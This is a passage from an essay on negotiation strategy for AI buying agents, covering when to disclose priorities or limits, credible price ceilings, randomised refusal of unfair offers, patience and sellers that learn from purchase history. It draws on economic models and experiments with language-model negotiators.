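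If a buyer can only prove its exact value or say nothing, disclosure never helps it against a single seller. A buyer that proves its value pays that full amount, so every buyer whose value is above the price for silent buyers stays silent. With those high-value buyers in the silent group, the seller has no reason to charge the group less than 50. Disclosure can even leave buyers worse off. If the seller takes silence to mean a value of 100, no buyer gains by staying silent, so all of them may disclose, pay their full value and gain nothing from the trade.

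Buyers do better if they can prove that their value lies within a range. Suppose the ranges in use are 50 to 100, 25 to 50, 12.5 to 25 and so on. The seller's best price for each range is its lowest value, so everybody buys. The seller averages 33.3 and the buyers 16.7, and nobody pays more than the old price of 50. A buyer with a value of 60 would pay less in the 25-to-50 group but cannot prove that it belongs there. It could prove a narrower range, such as 50 to 65, but the seller in this model assumes the highest value in any unfamiliar range and would charge 65.

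The scheme works only if buyers and sellers share the same convention, and the model also allows much worse ones, including the one where everybody discloses everything. An agent that announces a range when others don't follow the convention may get a price at the top of it. Ali and colleagues suggest that a platform or intermediary could verify the ranges and coordinate their use. Even then, a seller that keeps records of past purchases may learn where in the range a buyer falls.

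With a second seller, all-or-nothing disclosure is enough to help the buyer. In an example from the paper, two sellers stand at opposite ends of a line, and a buyer between them pays to travel to the one it chooses. Distance can stand for any reason to prefer one seller. Suppose the line is 200 miles long, travel costs $1 a mile and the product costs nothing to make. If neither seller knows where the buyer is, both charge $200, so a buyer 10 miles from the nearer seller spends $210 in all.

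Suppose this buyer proves its location only to the farther seller. That seller cuts its price to zero to have any chance of a sale, which gives the buyer an alternative costing $190. Because the nearer seller hears nothing, it infers that the buyer is within 50 miles, but it doesn't know exactly where. Its best price is $100, and the buyer spends $110 in total. If the buyer had revealed its location to both sellers, the nearer one would have charged $180.

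A buyer with little preference between two sellers does best by telling both of them so, since neither can then count on its business. Other buyers should tell the less attractive seller how much better its offer has to be, and hide their preference from the favourite. This works only if messages are private and sellers do not pass them on.

It also requires real rivals. Chen, Shi and Zhang (2025), in *Welfare of Competitive Price Discrimination with Captive Consumers*, analyse a market with two sellers, where some customers can buy from only one of them. The division of the market that earns the sellers the most always leaves consumers worse off than uniform prices would.

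### Knowing less about one's own value

A buyer can sometimes get a lower price by limiting what it learns about an item's value. Suppose the buyer does not yet know what the item is worth to it, and the seller knows how the buyer will investigate but not what it will find. If the buyer will learn its exact value, the seller charges 50 and the buyer's average surplus is 12.5, as before. If the buyer will learn nothing, its estimate stays at 50, so the seller charges 50 and the buyer gets no surplus on average.

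Now suppose the buyer will learn only whether its value is above 62. The item is worth 31 to the buyer on average if the value is not above 62, and 81 if it is. The seller can charge 31 and always sell, or charge 81 and sell 38 percent of the time, which earns 30.8 on average. The seller therefore charges 31, and the buyer's average surplus rises to 50 − 31 = 19.

Roesler and Szentes (2017), in *Buyer-Optimal Learning and Monopoly Pricing*, find the best way for the buyer to learn. In this market it brings the price down to about 20.4 and leaves the buyer about 29.6. The buyer's estimates have to be spread so that

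probability of an estimate of at least p = 20.4 / p

for every price p between 20.4 and about 87. The seller's average revenue is then p × 20.4/p = 20.4 at each of those prices, so it has nothing to gain by asking for more than the lowest.

The drawback is that the buyer sometimes buys an item worth less to it than the price. It also has to avoid learning more about its value after seeing the price. At a price of 31, it would like to check whether its value is above 31, but a seller who expected a full check would go back to charging 50. An AI agent with only a coarse brief from its principal might get some of the benefit, but only if the seller knew about the brief and believed that the agent could not ask for more detail.

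### Priorities and limits

Most deals have several terms, and it is often safer for an agent to tell the other side which ones matter most to it than to reveal its limit. Suppose the server's buyer and seller have provisionally agreed on a price of 56, with an extended warranty and ordinary delivery. On these terms the server is worth 80 to the buyer and costs the seller 30, so the buyer gains 24 and the seller 26.

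The warranty is worth 6 to the buyer and costs the seller 12. Next-day delivery would be worth 15 to the buyer and cost the seller 3. Neither side knows the other's figures. If the buyer says that fast delivery matters more to it than the warranty, the seller can offer to replace the warranty with next-day delivery at the same price, and each side gains 9.

| | Buyer's surplus | Seller's surplus | Total |
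|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty, ordinary delivery, price 56 | 24 | 26 | 50 |
| Next-day delivery, no warranty, price 56 | 33 | 35 | 68 |
| The same package after the buyer reveals its limit, price 88 | 1 | 67 | 68 |

In the last row, the buyer also reveals that it would pay up to 89 for the new package, and the seller can make a final offer. The total stays at 68 because knowing the limit does not help the seller improve any of the terms.

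Disclosing a limit can increase the total gain only if the deal would otherwise fail. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) shows how a deal can fail when both sides use agents. Suppose the seller's agent promises to leave buyers a fifth of the item's value, and the buyer's agent insists on getting a fifth. If the seller's agent estimates the value at 100 and the buyer's agent estimates it at 80, the seller asks 80 and the buyer will pay at most 64, so they don't trade even though both agents follow the same rule. Evidence that the item is worth less to the buyer than the seller thinks, or proof of the most the buyer will pay, could make the deal possible. But a counteroffer of 60 might work as well and would reveal less.

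Disclosing a priority also carries some risk. A seller who hears that delivery is important may charge extra for it, and the buyer in the example would still accept a surcharge of 8. The agent can protect itself by proposing the whole exchange at once: next-day delivery instead of the warranty, at the same price. It should say which term matters more without saying how much either is worth. It should also hold back priorities that suggest a generous budget, such as wanting lossless audio.

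### Whether language models exploit what they know

Cosentino and colleagues directly tested the effect of disclosing priorities in car negotiations. They ran 100 negotiations in each of four conditions, giving a ranked list of the other side's priorities to neither agent, to one or the other, or to both. They scored each side's result from 0 (its walk-away point) to 1 (its ideal deal).

| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
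|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Neither side gained reliably from what it knew. The informed buyer's improvement of 0.016 is about the size of the statistical error. The informed seller scored 0.044 lower than the uninformed one, though that could also be chance. The agents understood the lists, but when they moved their offers towards what the other side wanted, they usually got nothing in return on the terms they cared about most. Sellers that gave up their preferred car model or interior did not get a higher price. Requiring each agent to name a concession and a demand before every offer did not make the deals more efficient.

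If a failed negotiation counts as zero, the buyer averages about 0.56 whether or not it volunteers its priorities to the seller. Its score in the table is 0.069 higher when only the seller was informed, but the scores appear to cover completed deals only, and more negotiations failed in that condition. The case for sharing is better when both sides do it, since the combined score then rises slightly even after allowing for failures.

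Training can make a seller much better at using what it learns about buyers. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a fairly small open model, Qwen3-30B, to sell one item to one of three buyers. The buyers' hidden budgets were about half the list price, about three quarters of it, and slightly more than all of it. Every buyer opened at 25 to 30 percent of the list price, so the first offers revealed little about their budgets. The seller had seven messages to divide among the three buyers. It was rewarded for the share it captured of the gap between its cost and the list price, and penalized for breaking its instructions, for example by selling below cost.

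| Seller | Negotiations ending in a deal | Share of the gap captured per deal | Deals made with the richest buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, trained | 82.8% | 70.0% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 35.5% | 4.8% | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 68.0% | 18.1% | 38.2% |

The trained seller learned to ask several buyers for the full list price and see who raised their offer. In one negotiation, the item cost the seller $18.75 and was listed at $34.99. The richest buyer raised its offer from $10.45 to $18 and then to $32.50, which the seller accepted. GPT-5.1 contacted more buyers on average but often settled for the one with the middle budget.

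The advantage was smaller in a less controlled test with five buyers, more varied budgets and unrestricted opening offers. The trained seller captured 77 percent of the gap per deal but closed only 71 percent of negotiations, while GPT-5.1 captured 42 percent and closed 95 percent. The trained seller's average reward was 0.54, against 0.40 for GPT-5.1.

An agent should therefore not disclose its limit just because untrained models make poor use of it. The buyers in this experiment were trained to protect their surplus, yet the seller learned to identify the richest one from their counteroffers after only 72 rounds of training updates. A buyer usually cannot tell whether a seller is trained, and a limit disclosed to an unskilled seller may stay in a log that a more skilled one reads later. The experiment covered only bargaining over price, however, so it does not show that training would also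 teach a seller to exploit a buyer's list of priorities.

### Choosing what to disclose

The right disclosure depends on the kind of fact and on whether the seller has rivals.

| Fact | One seller, who sets the price | Several competing sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Which terms matter more | Disclose by proposing a swap at a stated price | Disclose to all of them |
| The most the principal will pay | Conceal | Conceal, and cite a real rival offer instead |
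| A preference for one seller | Does not arise | Conceal from the favourite and disclose to the others |
| Evidence that the item is worth less to the buyer than the seller thinks | Disclose if the asking price is above the limit | Disclose to any seller asking too much |
| A verified range for the value | Disclose only through a scheme that many buyers use | Seldom needed |

The table assumes that the seller can set a different price for each buyer. If it must charge everyone the same posted price, the agent can describe its principal's needs more freely, although the seller may still steer it towards expensive products. The limit is also less sensitive if the agent makes the final offer, because the seller can then only accept or refuse. If a marketplace's protocol can release both sides' priorities simultaneously, neither side has to reveal its own first.

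When a seller asks for its budget, the agent can decline without deceiving the seller. The seller learns nothing from "I don't discuss budgets" if the agent gives that answer whatever its limit is. But if the agent states low limits and declines only when its limit is high, the seller can infer a high limit from the refusal and raise the price.

Stating a false limit is dishonest and also riskier. If a buyer with a limit of 80 claims it can pay only 60, and the seller's cost is 65, the seller may walk away from a deal that would have left them 15 to share. If the buyer claims 60 and then pays 70, the seller has reason to ignore its next claim. A lie can also make the product or service worse for the buyer. ZipRecruiter used customers' registration answers to match them with applicants, so a company that misdescribed itself to get a lower price would have got less suitable candidates. Once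 sellers expect false limits, buyers with truly low limits can no longer get a discount by stating them.

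## Setting the rule for accepting and refusing offers

Suppose concealment has failed and the seller of the server knows the buyer's limit is 80. The seller's asking price now depends on which offers it expects the buyer's agent to refuse. If the agent accepts any price that beats no deal, the seller asks 79 and the buyer gains 1.

Economists study this situation in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. As the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky explains in *Ultimatum Game* (2016), a responder who accepts any positive amount will get $1 from a proposer who knows this. The proposer chooses that offer by predicting the response, and would offer more to a responder who refuses small amounts. The standard analysis leaves out this influence on the offer. It treats refusing the dollar as irrational because the offer has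 already been made and a refusal cannot improve it.

People do turn down low offers. In experimental results Yudkowsky quotes, responders accepted offers of $5 out of $10 96% of the time, offers of $4 79% of the time and offers of $1 only 20% of the time. Proposers who offered $5 therefore earned $4.80 on average, while those who offered $1 earned $1.80.

An agent should choose its rule for accepting and refusing offers in advance, by comparing the offers that different rules would attract, and keep to it when an offer arrives. It helps if the counterparty can model the agent. For example, a server might be worth 80 to the buyer and cost the seller 40. If the seller rehearses against a copy of the buyer's agent and finds that it refuses 79, the seller has a reason to ask for less. If the seller cannot discover the rule, refusing 79 just loses the deal, although the buyer loses only 1 and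 the seller loses 39. Refusing can also protect the buyer's terms in later deals if the two will meet again.

### A ceiling below the true value

The simplest rule is a fixed ceiling below what the item is worth. Suppose the server is worth 80 to the buyer, and the seller's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 60. The seller knows its own cost and the buyer's rule, and makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the buyer will pay at most b, every seller whose cost is below b asks exactly b, and the others walk away. For ceilings up to 60, the buyer's average surplus is

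(80 − b) × b/60,

which is highest at b = 40.

| Ceiling | Deals made | Buyer's average surplus | Seller's average surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 (the true value) | 100% | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 100% | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| 50 | 83% | 25 | 20.8 | 45.8 |
| 40 | 67% | 26.7 | 13.3 | 40 |
| 30 | 50% | 25 | 7.5 | 32.5 |

With a ceiling of 40, the buyer earns 26.7 on average instead of nothing, but a third of the deals fail. Each failed deal would have produced a gain, since even the most expensive seller's cost is below 80. A ceiling of 50 halves the number of failures and reduces the buyer's average earnings by only 1.7, so it is the better choice for a principal who needs a server soon.

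The best ceiling depends on the agent's estimate of sellers' costs. If costs are spread evenly over some range, the best ceiling is either the highest cost or the midpoint between the lowest cost and the buyer's value, whichever is lower. For example, if costs run from 20 to 60 and the buyer's value is 80, the best ceiling is 50, which earns 22.5 on average, while a ceiling of 40 would earn 20.

The agent can safely make an exception only for a seller that proves its cost is above the ceiling, and then it should pay little more than the proven cost. A seller may say, without proof, that its cost is 50 and ask for 55. Accepting would leave the buyer 25 better off than no deal, but if the agent agrees, sellers with costs of 10 will soon make the same claim.

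### Making the ceiling believable

A buyer's price ceiling changes the seller's offer only if the seller believes in it. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Thomas Schelling (1956) asked how a buyer who values a house at $20,000 could persuade the seller that he will pay no more than $16,000. Schelling proposed making the claim true, since true claims are easier to prove than false ones. The buyer could make an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would then leave him worse off than not buying, and he could prove this by showing the seller the bet.

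Schelling also saw that the seller could get around this arrangement by offering the third party a small sum to cancel the bet. A buyer's representative is in a stronger position if a board of directors has authorised up to $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. Schelling observed that an agent's instructions give bargaining power when they are hard to change and the other side can see this.

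A principal can easily give a software agent a spending limit that it cannot exceed, but proving the limit to a seller is harder, because any agent can claim that it cannot pay more than 40. A marketplace could help by confirming that the agent's account holds only 40 and that nobody can add money before the offer expires. The agent must also be unable to ask the principal for a higher limit during the negotiation, because sellers will hold firm more often if the agent can respond by asking for more.

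An agent can state a binding ceiling without making a false claim about the buyer's value. If it has authority to pay only up to 40, it tells the truth when it says it cannot pay 41, and it does not reveal that the server is worth 80 to the buyer.

Visible instructions do not determine which side benefits. In *Observable Contracts*, Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) proved that in games where both players act through delegates whose contracts are common knowledge, any outcome that cannot be improved for one player without hurting the other can become the only equilibrium. In *Unobserved Delegation*, Fershtman and Kalai (1997) found that delegating can help even when the other side cannot observe it, depending on the type of delegation, whether the interaction can be repeated, and how likely the other side is to find out. A seller is more likely to find out when the delegate is software it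 can rehearse against.

### When both sides commit

The seller can use the same tactic. Schelling imagined a culture in which the words "cross my heart" make an offer absolutely binding. When the two sides bargain face to face, whoever says the words first wins. When they bargain by letter, each may sign a binding demand before reading the other's, and then they cannot trade. Two principals who fix their agents' instructions before the agents meet run the same risk. If the buyer's ceiling is 40 and the seller's floor is 60, the server stays unsold even if it cost the seller nothing.

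Each side often suspects that the other cannot concede, but cannot be sure. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) models this case. Each party has some chance of being inflexible, meaning it always demands a fixed share and never accepts less. A flexible party can imitate an inflexible one in the hope that the other side gives in first.

The result is a standoff in which each side concedes at a random moment. Fanning and Wolitzky (2020), in *Reputational Bargaining*, a survey of this research, give the rate. If the parties demand shares d_i and d_j that add up to more than 1, and waiting shrinks party i's gains at rate r_i, then party j concedes at the rate

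λ_j = r_i × (1 − d_j) / (d_i + d_j − 1).

At this rate, party i is just willing to keep waiting. The numerator is what i loses by not taking the offered share immediately, and the denominator is the extra share i gets if j gives in.

Suppose the server costs the seller 40 and is worth 80 to the buyer, so there is 40 to divide. Each side demands 60 percent of it, which means the buyer insists on a price of 56 and the seller on 64. Each side's gain shrinks by 1 percent for every minute of waiting, and each side has a 5 percent chance of being inflexible. In each minute, a side that is still holding out has about a 2 percent chance of conceding, and after 150 minutes all the flexible parties have conceded. On average, a flexible party gains 16, the same as if it had conceded at the start, while an even split would have given each side 20. If both demand 80 percent, the standoff can last six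 times as long, and a flexible party gains only 8.

In this model, a smaller demand puts more pressure on the other side to concede. If the buyer demands 55 percent and the seller 80 percent, the seller gives in immediately about 81 percent of the time. The buyer's offer is attractive, so the seller will wait only if it thinks the buyer is quite likely to concede in the next few minutes. If the buyer doesn't, the seller soon concludes that the buyer is inflexible. On average, a flexible buyer gains 19.4 and a flexible seller 18, so both do better than in the standoff where each demands 60 percent.

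Abreu and Gul show that the delay disappears as the chance of inflexibility approaches zero. Automated negotiation probably raises that chance, since some agents really do have fixed instructions. A buyer whose counterparties are likely to have fixed floors should consider a ceiling somewhat above 40, the best ceiling against fully flexible sellers.

### Refusing unfair offers at random

An agent with a ceiling of 60 refuses 61, even when both sides would gain 19 or more at that price. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), Yudkowsky proposed a more forgiving principle, under which an agent may accept terms it considers unfair to itself only if the other side also does worse than it would under fair terms.

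In Yudkowsky's example, the fair outcome gives each side 12 and a breakdown gives each side 8. An agent can accept 10 for itself and 11 for the other side, but should refuse 11 for itself and 13 for the other side. Neither side can then profit by exaggerating what it considers fair, and two sides that honestly disagree still do better than a breakdown. *Cooperative Oracles* extends the idea to games in which each player regards a set of outcomes as fair.

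In a sale where only the price is negotiable, a higher price always gives the seller more, so the agent cannot apply the principle by naming a different price. The *Ultimatum Game* article solves this problem by having the agent accept an unfair offer at random, with a probability low enough that the other side gains nothing on average by making it.

Take a server worth 80 to the buyer that costs the seller 40, and suppose the agent considers 60 fair. The seller gains 20 at that price and 30 at a price of 70. If the agent accepts 70 with a probability just under 2/3, the seller's average gain from asking for it is just under 20. In general, let f be the fair price, c the seller's cost and p an asking price above f. The acceptance probability q has to satisfy

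q × (p − c) < f − c, so q < (f − c) / (p − c).

To stay just below this limit, Yudkowsky raises the fraction to the power 1.01. In the server example, that gives the following results.

| Asking price | Chance that the agent accepts | Seller's average gain | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100% | 20.00 | 20.0 |
| 61 | 95.2% | 19.99 | 18.1 |
| 65 | 79.8% | 19.96 | 12.0 |
| 70 | 66.4% | 19.92 | 6.6 |
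| 79 | 50.9% | 19.87 | 0.5 |

The rule protects the buyer only by discouraging high asking prices. When a seller asks 70 anyway, the buyer's average gain falls by two thirds.

Yudkowsky's readers disagreed about whether the small extra penalty was necessary. Without it, the seller would earn exactly 20 at any price from 60 to 80. Some saw this as the most efficient arrangement because it loses the fewest deals. Others objected that a seller who earns the same either way might as well ask for 79.

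The penalty matters more when the seller cannot tell this agent from buyers that accept anything. At the power of 1.01, asking 70 costs the seller only 0.08 on average, so it becomes profitable if 1 percent of buyers always accept 70. Raising the power to 1.1 keeps asking 70 unprofitable until about 7 percent of buyers always accept it, and the agent still accepts 61 about 95 percent of the time. If half of all buyers always accept 70, the agent must refuse that price at least two thirds of the time to deter the seller from asking it.

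A refusal also has to be final. If the agent would still buy at 60 after refusing 70, the seller can try 70 first and average a profit of nearly 27. If the seller can ask 70 three times, with a new random draw each time, the agent will accept 96 percent of the time. The two sides can haggle beforehand, but the agent has to make clear which offer it will treat as final. If it refuses that offer, it has to leave, even if the seller then offers 60.

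### When the agent is wrong about fairness or cost

Suppose the seller honestly believes that 65 is fair, perhaps because it spent time testing the server. The agent refuses this price about a fifth of the time, so the buyer gains 12 on average instead of the 15 it would get from always accepting, and the seller gains 20 instead of 25. If the seller honestly believes that 70 is fair, about a third of the deals fail. The agent can't avoid these losses by making exceptions for honest sellers, because every seller would then claim to be honest. It can reduce them by agreeing with the seller on a public reference price before either side makes a final offer.

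A commenter in the online discussion *Probabilistic Negotiation* objects that random refusals cannot draw better offers from a rational opponent than a fixed threshold would, and may tempt an optimistic one to gamble on a greedier offer. That is correct for a seller who knows the threshold and can afford to meet it, since such a seller asks 60 under either rule. But random refusal saves many deals with sellers who don't share the agent's view of fairness, and this benefit has to be weighed against the risk of encouraging others to gamble on a higher price.

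Mistakes about the seller's cost are more dangerous. Suppose the agent believes the cost is 40 when it is really 50. The seller gains only 10 at the supposedly fair price of 60, but averages 13.3 by asking 70 and 14.8 by asking 79, so it now earns the most by asking the highest price. If the real cost is 30, high prices earn the seller less on average than 60 does, but the agent refuses them more often than necessary. The agent could accept a price of 70 just under 75 percent of the time and still deter the seller from asking it.

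An agent that knows only a range for the seller's cost can protect itself by using the highest likely cost in the formula. If that cost is 50, the agent would accept a price of 70 a little less than half the time. The cost should include the seller's other opportunities, as Yudkowsky pointed out in a 2013 post. If the seller could get 50 from another buyer, its cost is at least 50. Once costs of 60 or more are likely, the formula no longer works, because some sellers cannot trade at the "fair" price. A fixed ceiling then works better, since the agent can set it without knowing the particular seller's cost.

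### Leaving the draw to a program

Random refusal works only if the seller cannot predict the outcome. If the seller can tell when the agent is about to accept 70, it will ask 70 then and 60 otherwise. Language models generate text by random sampling, which might seem to suit them to making unpredictable choices. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested this with three commercial models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash) and three open-weight ones (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning).

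Foster separated two skills. One is choosing the right probabilities, and the other is acting on probabilities that someone else has chosen.

To test the choice of probabilities, Foster used a game called asymmetric matching pennies. The first player chooses Top or Bottom, and the second chooses Left or Right. The first player wants the choices to match (Top with Left, or Bottom with Right), and the second wants them to differ. Foster varied the first player's prize for matching on Top from two to eight times the basic prize. However large that prize is, the first player's sound strategy is to choose Top exactly half the time, because the opponent then has nothing to exploit. If the first player chose Top more often as the prize grew, the opponent could anticipate this and choose Right.

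None of the models played this way when they reasoned before answering and had no randomising tool. At the largest prize, they chose Top in 95 to 99.7 percent of their replies, about as often as human subjects had in an earlier experiment. At the smallest prize, their choices looked evenly split only because they nearly always picked the first option listed and Foster had varied the order. In many of the replies that Foster read, the models worked out the correct probabilities and then argued for a single choice.

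The second task was to choose one letter with a stated probability and another otherwise. When the two probabilities were unequal, the reasoning models picked the more likely letter in all but 52 of 14,400 decisions. A bargaining agent that behaved this way would accept 70 almost every time when told to accept it with probability 2/3, and the seller would gain 30 instead of 20. If told to accept with probability 0.45, the agent would almost always refuse.

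Showing the models their earlier choices created new patterns. When told to choose evenly, Gemma 4 picked each letter exactly five times in each of its 48 ten-decision sequences, so anyone who had seen nine of the choices could predict the tenth.

Foster then gave the models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. In the task with stated probabilities, the average error fell from 15–19 percentage points to 0.9–3 points, close to what chance alone would produce.

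The tool helped less in the game, where the models had to choose the probabilities themselves and could ignore the tool. Gemma 4 used it in 98 percent of decisions at the smallest prize but only 7 percent at the larger ones. To measure the remaining weakness, Foster found the best reply to one half of each model's choices and scored it against the other half. An opponent could earn 4 to 14 percent more against Qwen3.8, Gemini, Gemma 4 or Nemotron than against sound play. The gains against Haiku and Luna were too small to distinguish from zero. These figures are estimates of what an observant opponent could earn, since no money changed hands and no live opponent was adapting.

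Foster recommends supplying a randomising device and, where the right probabilities are known, prescribing them. A bargaining agent can go further and leave the whole decision to accept or refuse to ordinary code. The model haggles until the seller makes its final offer. A program then calculates the acceptance probability, draws a random number, and either closes the deal or ends the negotiation. The model never has to decide whether to use the randomising device, and a persuasive seller cannot talk it into ignoring the result. The program should also store the result for each item, so that the seller cannot get a second draw by returning under another name.

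### Patience

Ceilings and random refusals both require an agent to turn down offers that would leave it better off than no deal. When negotiations have several rounds, an agent can also refuse because it expects a better price soon. It doesn't need to commit to this in advance, because refusing is in its interest at the time.

Rubinstein's formula rests on this reasoning, with δ again the fraction of its value that a gain keeps when it comes one round later. Let x_buyer and x_seller be the shares of the total surplus that each side gets when it is its turn to propose. A proposer has to leave the other side as much as that side would get by refusing and making its own proposal in the next round. Roldán (2017), in slides also titled *Bargaining and Reputation*, states this as a pair of equations, which for a buyer and a seller are

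1 − x_seller = δ_buyer × x_buyer
1 − x_buyer = δ_seller × x_seller.

Solving them gives the seller's share in the formula, (1 − δ_buyer) / (1 − δ_buyer × δ_seller).

Suppose again that the server is worth 80 and costs 40, and that the seller proposes first. If both fractions are 0.9, the price is about 61, and the buyer should refuse anything higher. If the buyer's fraction drops to 0.7, the price rises to 72. If the seller's drops to 0.7 instead, the price falls to 51. In theory all three deals close in the first round, because each side can work out what it would get by waiting.

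Language models take longer to reach a deal than theory predicts. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over quantity and payment between a seller and a buyer, where only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, and told both agents each side's δ. In the main set of 2,160 negotiations, where each model bargained with a copy of itself, 98.9 percent ended in agreement. The deals took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in a theoretical benchmark for sound play.

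Before accounting for delay, the models captured 95.4 percent of the available surplus. Delay then removed another 21 to 34 percent of it, depending on δ. The total shortfall, which also includes failed deals and badly chosen quantities, averaged 33.8 percent. These losses depend on δ values between 0.4 and 0.9 per round, which Liang and Xu describe as a stress test. A round between two programs takes seconds, so two extra rounds may in practice lose almost none of the surplus unless people have to approve each step.

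The models did respond to patience. Buyers got 70.9 percent of the surplus when they were the more patient side (0.9 against 0.4) and 40.2 percent when they were the less patient side. In theory they would get about 91 and 13 percent, so the models responded much less than they should have. The experiment's design explained only about 15 percent of the variation in the buyer's share. Patience accounted for 90 percent of that explained variation, but it is still a poor guide to how any one negotiation will end.

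Holding out longer was also associated with better results when unequal models met. The weaker model, GPT-5-mini, got 35.2 percent of the surplus when it bought from GPT-5.2, while GPT-5.2 got 52.3 percent when it bought from GPT-5-mini. As the seller, GPT-5.2 negotiated for 0.43 rounds longer than GPT-5-mini did, although it may also have bargained better in other ways.

A principal can tell its agent to be more or less patient than the principal is. Liang and Xu tested patience values of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 for one side while keeping the other side at 0.9, and scored the results using the principal's true patience.

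| True δ | Agent's role | Most profitable instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Seller | 0.9 for all nine models |
| 0.9 | Buyer | 0.9 for four models, less for five |
| 0.7 | Seller | 0.9 for seven models, 0.7 for two |
| 0.7 | Buyer | 0.7 for four models, 0.9 for three, 0.4 for two |

Sellers therefore did well when instructed to be patient, even when delay was moderately costly. Buyers showed no such pattern, so a principal has to test the particular model before setting a buying agent's patience. Each comparison picks the best of three settings after seeing the results of 15 negotiations per setting, which exaggerates the gain from choosing well. The other agent was also told the instructed level of patience as a fact, so Liang and Xu did not test what happens when a seller has to infer the buyer's patience from its behavior.

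An agent told to hold out still needs a hard limit in code. All the agents had instructions to refuse contracts that would lose them money, but 19.2 percent of negotiations with the oldest model from each company ended in a contract that lost money for one side. None of the negotiations with the companies' flagship models did.

Liang and Xu recommend limiting delay with caps on the number of rounds and procedures for final offers. A cap that the seller knows about can cost the buyer money, because it determines who makes the last offer. Suppose two rounds remain, both fractions are 0.9, and the buyer's agent will accept any gain in the last round. If the seller makes the last offer, it can take the whole surplus of 40 then, which is worth 36 to it now, so the buyer has to offer 76 immediately. If the buyer makes the last offer, the seller can ask only 44 now. The agent should keep its cap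 private or arrange to make the last offer itself. If it can do neither, it needs a ceiling or a random refusal for the final round.

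## Dealing repeatedly with a counterparty that learns

Within a single negotiation, refusing an offer can bring a better one. When the two sides will deal again, the seller can also use the buyer's answers to set the next price. A buyer that readily pays 79 for one server can expect a similar price for the next.

A party that reveals it can bear certain terms gets worse terms later, which economists call the ratchet effect. In *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, Laffont and Tirole (1988) studied a regulator that pays a firm to carry out a project in each of two periods. The regulator sees the project's cost, but not how efficient the firm is or how hard its manager worked. A firm that keeps its costs low in the first period faces a more demanding contract in the second, so it has a reason to look less efficient than it is. Laffont and Tirole mention garment workers at Levi's who hid inventory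 for this reason.

Laffont and Tirole's "The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts" proves that no first-period contract can get every type of firm to reveal its efficiency. If one did, the regulator would know exactly what each firm could do and would leave it no profit in the second period. A firm could avoid this by working slightly less hard and passing for a slightly less efficient one. It would lose almost nothing in the first period, because small changes near the best level of effort hardly affect its profit, and it would gain noticeably more in the second.

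### A rental over two periods

The same thing happens when a seller bases prices on purchase history. *Conditioning Prices on Purchase History* (Acquisti and Varian, 2001) analyses a seller that records whether each customer bought and sets the customer's next price accordingly. In one version of the model, a buyer can rent a machine in each of two periods from a single seller with no costs. The buyer values a rental at the same amount in both periods, either 100 (with probability 0.7) or 60, and only the buyer knows which. Both sides value gains in the second period half as much as gains in the first.

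A short-sighted buyer accepts any price up to its value. The seller asks 100 first, and only a high-value buyer accepts. In the second period the seller asks 100 again if the buyer accepted and 60 if it refused, so it always makes a sale. On average it earns

0.7 × 100 + ½ × (0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 60) = 70 + 44 = 114,

and the buyer keeps nothing.

A far-sighted high-value buyer knows that if it accepts the first price, the second will be 100. If it refuses and the seller takes it for a low-value buyer, it will pay 60 in the second period and gain 40, which is worth 20 now. It should therefore accept a first price only if the price is 80 or less, which leaves it at least 20. The seller's best opening price falls to 80, and the seller earns 0.7 × 80 + 44 = 100.

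If the seller can bind itself to ignore the history and charge 100 in both periods, a high-value buyer gains nothing by refusing, so it rents twice. The seller then earns 0.7 × 100 × 1.5 = 105.

| | First price | Second price | Seller's average total | High-value buyer's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted buyer | 100 | 100 after a purchase, 60 after a refusal | 114 | 0 |
| Far-sighted buyer | 80 | 100 after a purchase, 60 after a refusal | 100 | 20 |
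| Seller bound to ignore history | 100 | 100 | 105 | 0 |

A buyer can therefore gain by refusing a price that would leave it better off today. The seller loses 5 by keeping records, because far-sighted buyers expect it to use them. It cannot avoid this loss just by announcing that it will ignore the records, because buyers know that it earns more by offering 60 after a refusal.

High-value buyers should sometimes accept a first price above 80. If they always refused a first price of 90, the seller would learn nothing from a refusal and would ask 100 in the second period, so a high-value buyer would have done better to accept 90. Acquisti and Varian point out that the buyer has to use a mixed strategy in such cases. In this example, a high-value buyer accepts a first price between 80 and 100 about 36 percent of the time. Of the buyers who refuse, 60 percent then have the high value, so the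 seller earns the same from a second price of 60 or 100. The seller's best opening price is still 80, because it earns less than 60 in total if it opens higher.

### When tracking pays

Acquisti and Varian show that a seller able to commit to its prices never gains from using purchase history if all buyers are far-sighted and their values stay constant. Tracking buyers raises profit when enough of them are short-sighted. In the rental example, charging 100 first and then 60 to those who refused earns more than 105 only if about nine in ten or more of the high-value buyers are short-sighted. The far-sighted ones still gain 20 each by waiting.

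Short-sighted buyers lose most when the seller would otherwise have charged everyone the low price. If only 55 percent of buyers had the high value, a seller without records would charge 60 in both periods and earn 90. A high-value buyer's surplus would be 40 in each period, worth 60 in total after discounting. A seller that tracked short-sighted buyers would open at 100 and earn 96, and the high-value buyers would keep nothing.

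Tracking can also be profitable if it lets the seller improve its service to returning customers, for example with one-click ordering, and if high-value buyers care more about the improvement than other buyers do. An agent that can fill in an order form instantly should not pay much for one-click ordering.

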